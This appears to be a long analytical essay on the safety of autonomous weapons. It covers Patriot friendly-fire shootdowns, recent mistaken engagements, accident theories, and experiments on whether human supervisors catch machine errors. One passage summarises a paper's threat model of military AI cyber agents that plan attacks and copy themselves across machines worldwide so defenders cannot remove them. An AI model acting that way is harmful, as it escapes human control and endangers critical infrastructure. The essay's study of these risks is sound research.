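Commanders have selfish reasons to avoid a weapon that might attack their own troops. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, does not make quite this point in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), but the history he gives supports it. He traces American use of self-guiding weapons to May 1943, when a torpedo called Fido first homed in on German submarines by sound.

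The Pentagon has been much warier of weapons that choose their own targets. CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. After the 1991 Gulf War, engineers developed a small flying weapon called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high and never fielded it. A data link would have let a human intervene, but it would have added cost and a weakness for an enemy to exploit.

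Soldiers can be just as cautious. Lewis reports that when headquarters sent unfamiliar equipment to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, they sometimes used less capable weapons that they knew, or went without.

Work concludes that weapons with autonomous functions have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades, but few of his examples are fully autonomous. Most are homing torpedoes, guided bombs and similar weapons whose targets a human selects, and humans supervise the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system. Of the fully autonomous American weapons he describes, CAPTOR was meant for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened. The Navy never used its searching anti-ship missile, the TASM, in combat, and LOCAAS never entered service. These cases are good evidence of American restraint but provide almost no evidence about how fully autonomous weapons behave in battle.

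Work also does not think that a human must always be able to stop a weapon. He describes a bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a group of armoured vehicles. Each warhead picks its own target within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. If rules required that supervision, he argues, commanders might turn to unguided weapons and kill more civilians. He uses "control" mainly to mean that people decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, where and for how long.

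Competition could weaken this restraint. The Pentagon could risk giving up LOCAAS because no enemy was close to defeating the United States. Scharre observes that a state fighting for its existence may logically accept greater risks with its weapons, and Ukraine is now in that position. Work has acknowledged the pressure. According to the NZ Herald, he said while in office that authoritarian regimes might prefer weapons that act independently because such weapons concentrate power in a few leaders' hands. In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), he predicted a "decisive advantage" for the side with the best algorithms and said that China was ahead in several areas.

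Militaries could give in to that pressure without a new weapons programme. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reported that designers were still building in human approval but that minor modifications would remove it. The temptation to make them is greatest when an enemy cuts the weapon's radio link.

Work's remedy is thorough testing, but Breaking Defense (2017) reported him as saying that nobody had yet connected enough AI systems in one network to see how they would interact. He was talking only about American systems, not the added problem of a rival's secret software. The commanders' caution is real, and it is strongest where a malfunction would kill their own troops. It protects civilians on the other side less, and it protects them least when the commanders would otherwise be defeated.

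### Fuel and ammunition as limits

Dubber and Lazar (2025) write in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a single rogue weapon is "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophic loss of control, because a drone can do no more harm once it runs out of fuel or ammunition. They add that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm even from weapons as powerful as nuclear ones.

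Suppose that Scharre's imaginary drones each carry six missiles and that each missile kills ten people. One faulty drone could then kill 60 people, and 84 could kill about 5,000. Killing 100 million would take almost 1.7 million drones, all failing before anyone could ground them. Limits on fuel and ammunition therefore rule out a global catastrophe from malfunction alone, for any fleet that exists or is likely soon. They don't rule out a mass-casualty accident, though industrial accidents can be that large too, as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal showed.

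They also don't limit a war that a few mistaken shots might start. Dubber and Lazar are somewhat reassured that nuclear-armed states have publicly said they prefer to keep AI away from launch authority. But a president who believes a rival has deliberately attacked can order a launch without AI.

The two philosophers raise the objection because they want to draw attention to a different danger, military cyber agents, which they define as AI systems that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks by themselves. Such an agent needs no fuel or ammunition and could copy itself onto machines around the world, so defenders would have to find every copy. To show that this is feasible, they divide a cyberattack into seven stages and cite existing AI tools for each. Their evidence is weakest for the last stage, in which the agent must decide for itself how to achieve its goal. They also point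 to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 even though they could not adapt.

This is a good argument that a cyber agent could be hard to remove, but a much weaker one that it would kill more people than a fleet of drones. Dubber and Lazar do not estimate deaths, and the damage from the two programs was financial. An agent would have to kill indirectly, for instance by cutting off water or electricity, and engineers could restore some services by hand. When the paper appeared, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. Dubber and Lazar also use "catastrophic" for smaller events. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale, and it killed well under one percent of 100 million people.

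Physical weapons such as drones cannot reproduce themselves, so their numbers depend on factories and on governments that choose to buy them. That gives people time to discover a flaw, although every drone built in the meantime will have it.

### Human-machine teams

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that even the most autonomous military systems usually work in teams with people. She worries less about autonomy than about automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who trusts a screen over contrary evidence could cause an accident or even an unintended conflict. In her view, requiring a human to approve each action creates "a false sense of security" because the human may approve the machine's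 mistakes.

Human intervention sometimes makes an accident more likely. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells the pilot to keep both hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the angle that the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and a pilot who tries to correct it is more likely to crash.

The example is sound, but it favours machines because a catapult launch is a short, standard manoeuvre with one correct outcome and no enemy trying to deceive the computer. Finding a target in a town differs in each of these respects. The Navy also tells the pilot to monitor the launch closely, so this is supervised autonomy and is weak evidence about a weapon that nobody can watch.

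If Kahn is right about automation bias, her argument weakens Scharre's proposed solution more than his account of the danger. He relies on a human controller to stop the second and third mistakes, and experiments on trust in machines give some idea of how often people do so. Careless controllers would weaken the case for semi-autonomous drones, but they would not make fully autonomous ones any safer. Kahn proposes better training, testing and doctrine, which she thinks armed forces could provide better than companies because they have far more control over the people who use their machines.

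### The factual questions in dispute

Both sides accept that software has faults, that soldiers make terrible mistakes and that a drone can carry only so much ammunition. They part on seven questions of fact:

1. Do automated weapons attack the wrong target more or less often than people doing the same job under the same conditions?
2. Do human supervisors notice a machine's errors, or do they approve most of what it proposes?
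3. Can anyone stop a failing weapon before it has done most of the damage it is capable of?
4. Do weapons with the same software fail together, or do differences in terrain, weather and software version spread the failures out?
5. How many working drones could a government or armed group obtain and bring within reach of a large number of people?
6. If the machines of two rival powers began shooting at each other, would the governments have enough time and information to stop?
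7. Do armed forces keep their own limits on autonomous weapons when they are losing a war?

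## How often automated weapons have hit the wrong target

Fully autonomous weapons have been used in combat too little to know how often they attack the wrong target. The nearest evidence comes from air defence, where software has identified targets for decades with a crew at the controls. In the best-known accidents there, a person either approved the shot or could have stopped it, so none involved a fully autonomous weapon. The two most closely studied happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missiles shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three aircrew.

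A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The same battery can therefore be a semi-autonomous or a supervised autonomous weapon, depending on its mode.

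Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where many friendly aircraft fly and the radar picture is much more ambiguous. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but this changed with the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each interception by hand.

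### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened to the second one.

The Patriot's computer identified missiles partly by how they flew. Its programmers had made the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, when they could have focused on the ones Iraq might have. As the Tornado began descending towards the base, its flight path met those criteria, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

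A second check should have caught the mistake. Military aircraft carry equipment called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which answers a coded radio signal with a coded reply. The battery sent the encrypted signal and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although the code would not have helped if the power failure had completely disabled the Tornado's IFF.

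The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was cut off from the wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They fired, as their rules allowed, and both airmen died. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the impact came three minutes after the computer's classification. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

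A human approved this attack, but with almost no new information. The crew relied on the same flight path and missing reply that had led the computer to misidentify the target.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the batteries' computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This precaution helped cause the second shootdown on 2 April.

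In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused a radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer overseeing the batteries from battalion level, wanted them to prepare and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode and the computer already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been and switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

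The battery's computer had selected a target that did not exist, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18, which neither the computer nor any person had chosen. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight. The director could have stopped the missile only if he had realised that his order had launched it.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. The batteries did not fire again in that campaign.

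### Two mistakes in 11 engagements or in 41,000 flights

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war. Two were against friendly aircraft, a high error rate of 18 percent. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the same war and judged its missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

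The panel also estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, since coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in airspace with some 60 batteries below. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 2.5 million pairings of a flight with a battery. This is only a rough guide, because no battery was in range of every flight and a battery could track the same flight more than once.

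| Two mistaken shootdowns, out of | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18 percent |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 |
| 2.5 million pairings of flight and battery | about 1 in 1.2 million |

The 18 percent error rate depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 900 instead of nine, and the Patriots had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 0.2 percent, although the Patriot would have been no better at recognising friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired none, every engagement would have been a mistake. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, and when real targets are that rare, even a very accurate system will produce a large share of false alarms.

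The right figure depends on what someone needs to know. A crew with a missile symbol on its screen needs to know how often such warnings are wrong, and two in 11 is the closest available answer. A pilot flying home needs to know the risk per flight. For predicting how a future weapon will perform, the most useful figure is its error rate per harmless object it encounters, because multiplying that rate by the number of such objects gives the expected number of mistakes. Suppose a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 20,000 for a military one. It will almost certainly make no mistakes on a desert road with 100 civilian vehicles, but a thousand such drones that each examine 1,000 civilian vehicles in a city will make about 50.

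The Patriot's error rate per flight makes the system look safer than it was, because most of the 41,000 flights never looked like a missile. The Tornado was at risk because its IFF was broken and it was descending towards a battery. There is no published count of flights in that position, but there may have been many, since the panel found that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. For the F/A-18, it might be better to count the hours the radars operated amid interference.

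Two accidents are also too few for a precise estimate. If the engagements were independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent for the error rate per engagement, and from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 for the rate per flight. The second shootdown took place under different procedures from the first, so a single error rate may not describe both.

There is also no human crew to compare with the Patriots, because nobody intercepts ballistic missiles without automation. But people made the opposite mistake in the same war. In a third friendly-fire incident listed by the Defense Science Board, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

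### What fired in the Red Sea and over Kuwait

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before a missile hit it. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

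The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking American ships. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, based on the Navy's investigation, shows that the captain decided to shoot. The investigators held him responsible and called the decision wrong given all the information available to him.

Automation contributed by giving him a false picture. The ship's IFF kept failing, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been out for about three hours earlier that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. Sailors thought all the friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier, and the two jets appeared on the ship's system as "unknown". After someone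 radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

The Navy later found that the software fault affecting the Gettysburg's IFF was present on other ships too, and it spent more than $55 million correcting this and other faults in their combat systems. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group as causes. Its summary of the shootdown does not mention software, which makes the failure look purely human. A human made the decision to fire, but partly because the ship's systems had given him wrong information, so the case would be misleading as evidence for either side.

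On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, which sounded like missiles fired from the ground. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot missile system was to blame, and presented the incident as a warning about AI in weapons.

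The evidence now suggests that a Kuwaiti pilot shot down the three American F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident no longer favoured the theory that missiles from the ground were responsible. In June, The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) repeated an American official's statement to the Wall Street Journal that one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. An unverified video shows the F/A-18 and an F-15E close together. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, thinks the weapon was probably a Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told him that the Sidewinder leaves the aircraft when the pilot presses the trigger, and that an accidental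 launch might explain one loss but not three.

Why the pilot fired remains unknown. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian airmen said their own raid caused the confusion, but they said so on Iranian state television and had reason to boast. In October the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause. The missiles steered themselves, but if the reports are right, the pilot mistakenly chose all three targets, so the incident is not evidence about automated target selection.

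In the latest case, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). In its statement, CENTCOM did not identify the other aircraft or explain how the target was chosen, so it is too early to classify the case.

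### Three explanations of such accidents

Investigators can usually list what went wrong, but it is harder to say which failures were avoidable. The answer determines how far anyone can reduce the error rate of future weapons.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Scharre adopts, is the most pessimistic. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that when small faults spread quickly, someone at the centre must have the authority to act at once, but if the system is also complex, only the people on the spot understand it well enough to act correctly. No organisation can fully satisfy both demands, so some accidents will happen even if the software works as its programmers intended. Ding's example is a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers showed a major Soviet nuclear attack and the military began preparing to retaliate. Someone had put training data into the system just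 as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well. Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution, and so was readying them when a missile seemed to be coming. But combined with a phantom target and the automatic mode, these precautions led to a pilot's death.

Supporters of high-reliability theory are more hopeful. They point to organisations that have run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines. These organisations study their failures, listen to experts whatever their rank, and let experienced operators depart from procedure when they need to. On this view, the Army could have prevented the Patriot shootdowns. Hawley's history supports this. In a 1992 paper he warned about the dangers of automated air defence, but after the Gulf War the Army cut its crews' training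 and experience. A member of the team that investigated the shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

Ding argues that both theories start too late, because they cover what armed forces do with a weapon once they have it. He looks at the earlier years, when a contractor is writing the software. If soldiers first try the system in final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and the contractor may never have learned how they will use it. The system then often has a confusing display or a flaw that appears only in the field.

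His clearest example is a Patriot battery that failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile in February 1991. The Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but one tenth cannot be written exactly in the binary numbers that computers use, so the clock lost about a ten-millionth of a second at every tick. After 100 hours of continuous operation, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

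Restarting the computer would have reset the error. Specialists had written a correction but gave it low priority, because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without a restart. The correction reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause and had a remedy. He also doubts that a better Army culture would have prevented it, because the trouble lay in the gap between the soldiers and the programmers. A supporter of high-reliability theory could answer that good organisations close such gaps.

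Ding tests his theory on four cases. Three are accidents: the Vincennes shootdown, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. The fourth is the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, where programmers repeatedly revised the software in response to its users and, he argues, reduced the risks. One success is too few to establish how much this way of working lowers accident rates. But unlike the other explanations, his accounts for why the Patriot had such an unsuitable automatic mode. Hawley says its designers included the mode partly because it was already available from Safeguard.

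The idea that the accident was unavoidable is much less convincing for the Tornado. The criteria for identifying a missile were too broad, the IFF was known to be unreliable and the battery lacked its communications equipment. Someone could have fixed each of these problems beforehand. But every large military operation begins with many known defects, and it is easier to see which ones mattered after an accident like this one, which killed two airmen.

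Dhahran also shows the danger of making a weapon less likely to fire. The failure to intercept one Scud there killed more than nine times as many people as the two mistaken shootdowns in 2003 combined. Hawley warns that there is often too little time to ask the Air Force for permission before stopping a ballistic missile, so the rule requiring permission, imposed after the F/A-18 shootdown, protected pilots but increased the risk to anyone a missile might have hit.

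### Machine and human recognition compared

Accident reports rarely show how many targets a weapon or a pilot identified correctly. Tests can, but armed forces seldom publish the results. *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Katrina Manson, Bloomberg, 2024) reports one of the few direct comparisons. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while the Maven system did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow.

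By those figures, the human error rate was 16 percent and the machine's was about 40 percent, rising to more than 70 percent in snow. The soldiers may also have done worse in snow, but the article gives no figure for them. These errors can include failures to detect a tank, which do not by themselves lead to an attack on the wrong target. Unintended engagements occur when the software mistakes something else, such as a tractor, for a tank.

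Targeting software can badly overestimate its own accuracy. Patrick Tucker's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* (Defense One, 2021) describes an experimental Air Force program that was trained to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about a quarter of the time but 90 percent confident in its answers. This is a problem for Arkin's argument that a robot can hold fire until it is sure, because waiting helps only if the robot's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. A rule that allowed this program to fire at 90 percent confidence would not have stopped it from firing.

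Image recognition has improved greatly since both reports, so neither gives the error rate of a current weapon. They are better evidence that a test score from one setting may be a poor predictor of performance in another. A drone trained on summer images of one front could perform very differently on another front in winter, and its buyers would not know until someone tested it there.

Figures on human error in combat are just as scarce. New Lines Magazine cites estimates that friendly fire causes up to a fifth of wartime casualties, but this is a share of casualties, not of decisions to fire, so it cannot be compared with a machine's error rate. People can misidentify targets even at close range. In 1994, as Newdick recalls, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. That one error caused more than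 eight times as many deaths as the two Patriot shootdowns. But pilots have also looked at a great many friendly aircraft and held their fire, and nobody knows how many.

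## Whether a human supervisor catches the machine's errors

Scharre wants a human to approve each attack, which is a safeguard only if that human notices when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have studied whether people do since the 1990s, mostly in aviation, and political scientists have recently begun experiments with soldiers. Their findings seem to conflict. In some experiments people made mistakes by following a machine, but in another, soldiers were less willing to act on a machine's intelligence than on a colleague's.

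### Errors of omission and commission

A person who relies on a machine can make an error of omission, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, or an error of commission, acting on the machine's wrong recommendation. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado made an error of commission.

Whether errors of commission or omission matter more depends on the weapon. The controller of a semi-autonomous drone has to approve each target, so the danger is an error of commission, such as agreeing when the software labels a tractor as a tank. A supervised weapon doesn't need its crew's approval, so the danger is an error of omission. If a gun in automatic mode starts tracking a friendly helicopter and the screen shows an incoming missile, the crew has to notice the mistake unprompted and intervene.

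Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known early experiment, published as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task that required them to watch gauges and respond to certain readings. Some also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. It was usually right, but the researchers made it fail a few times. When the aid missed a reading that needed a response, the students who had it missed the reading too about 41 percent of the time, while students without an aid missed the same readings about 3 percent of the time. When the aid recommended something wrong, students did it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

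### Identifying aircraft with a fallible adviser

The largest experiment with a military task used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants learned which features to look for and practised five times with no time limit. In the ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to decide, with part of the aircraft hidden.

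After each answer, most participants received advice from an adviser and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. They randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. With an AI adviser, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The other effects were small; describing the AI as extensively tested, for example, raised the rate by less than two percentage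 points.

But this measure combines people who dropped a wrong answer after good advice with people who dropped a right one after bad advice. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are more useful. Among those with the least AI background, only about half of the changes the researchers scored were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

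A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), counted the errors directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4 to 12 percent and 15 to 21 percent, do not overlap.

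Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's output even when it deserves trust, in about 45 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice. That figure is probably misleading, because the AI was right in only about half of those rounds, and participants would have had to reject its correct advice nine times out of ten to reach it. More likely, the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

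The 8.3 percent figure overstates how well the cadets supervised the machine, because it counts only people whom the machine led to a wrong answer. It leaves out those who made the same mistake as the machine on their own and so also failed to catch it. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, the cadets would have ended with the right answer in about 69 percent of the cases in which the machine was wrong, and the civilians in about a third. These estimates are rough, and may be too high because practice had no time limit. They suggest that a supervisor's own ability to recognise the target matters at least as much as scepticism about machines.

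It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may have helped, but do not claim to have proved it. One difficulty is that neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice once they accounted for each person's group. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also volunteers, about 45 percent of those invited, and may have taken the task more seriously.

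The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, although in this experiment the "tested" adviser was as likely to be wrong as the untested one. Trusting a tested system is sensible if the tests resemble the conditions of use. If they don't, the system can be confident and usually wrong, like the Air Force program that was 90 percent confident and right a quarter of the time.

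### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

Soldiers using a more realistic system were warier of the machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a military decision-support system. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" but does not give the size of the effect.

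*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants decided whether to approve proposed strikes. They were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

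The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a person, but it does not show that they would catch the computer's errors. Suppose officers approve 95 percent of the strikes that human analysts propose and 85 percent of those that a machine proposes. They trust the machine less but still approve most of its proposals, and we can't tell from these rates whether the strikes they refused were the bad ones.

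The effect of extra detail is also unclear. According to the abstract, explanations made participants evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, which should help them find mistakes. But a detailed explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

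### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. The aircraft experiments recorded whether people changed their minds after receiving advice, while the Israeli study compared trust in a machine with trust in a colleague. Someone who trusts a machine less than a colleague can still miss many of the machine's errors.

In the aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Drone controllers usually see the software's label first, and it may affect how they interpret the picture. Kahn and colleagues note that the best ways of reducing automation bias make people check the machine's output independently. Their experiment included such a check, so it may underestimate how often a controller would approve a wrong target.

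The experiments also used machines of very different accuracy. The aid the students used in 1999 was usually right, whereas the adviser in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for supervision, because armed forces will want to field the most accurate weapons they can. Someone who approves 50 targets a day from software that errs once in a thousand will see a mistake about every 20 days. By then, they will have approved hundreds of correct recommendations and have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

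Higher stakes seem to make people more cautious. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the machine when many civilians might die, and other research also finds people less willing to rely on algorithms for risky decisions. This is more reassuring for an air strike on a block of flats than for a drone controller who sees what looks like a lone military truck, because a misidentified target may seem to involve no civilians.

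Training can make people more or less likely to question a machine. West Point teaches its cadets to think about the limits of AI, while the Army had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system and react quickly. Time pressure seems to have had a modest effect in the aircraft experiments. Harder rounds, which combined less time with more hidden features, made people about three and a half percentage points more likely to change their answers, but no participant believed that a missile would strike if they hesitated.

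None of the military experiments involved nearly as many decisions as a real campaign. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, and an AI system that could generate 50 a day. An officer working alone could spend more than two working days on each target at the first rate, but less than ten minutes at the second, even with no breaks. An officer who is careful in a ten-round survey may be much less careful with the two-hundredth target of the week.

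Shereshevsky considers the volume of targets a deeper problem than automation bias. The laws of war permit armed forces to attack many things, but in the past they often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the time or people to find them all. Decision-support systems remove that limit, so a campaign could do far more damage than before even if officers caught every mistake. He presents this as a theoretical argument and says that nobody yet knows whether armies without such systems would destroy less.

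### The Vincennes and correct data that the crew misread

People can also reject a machine's output when it is correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a harmful case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

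Some of the crew may never have knowingly rejected what Aegis showed. The system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, as the Navy's investigators later found in the ship's data, but it did not label the aircraft an airliner on screen. In the few minutes before the shot, crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them and had sent a military code. The displays made such mistakes easier, because sailors had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether an aircraft was climbing.

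Still, the machine's data was more accurate than the crew's account of it, and a weapon that relied on this data might have spared the airliner. In the Tornado case, the Patriot's classification was wrong, and the crew would have done better to doubt it. Telling people either to trust machines more or to trust them less would prevent one of these accidents but make the other more likely.

The effect of human error also depends on what the human has the power to do. The captain of the Vincennes could order an attack himself, so his error could start an unintended engagement. A controller who can only approve or refuse the machine's proposals cannot start one. If that controller is too distrustful, he will refuse some correct attacks and miss enemy targets. Missing an incoming missile can kill many people, as happened at Dhahran, while refusing a drone's attack on a truck may do no more than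 let the truck get away.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claims about human checks in wartime concern Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. The NZ Herald reported that it gives each Palestinian in its data a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group.

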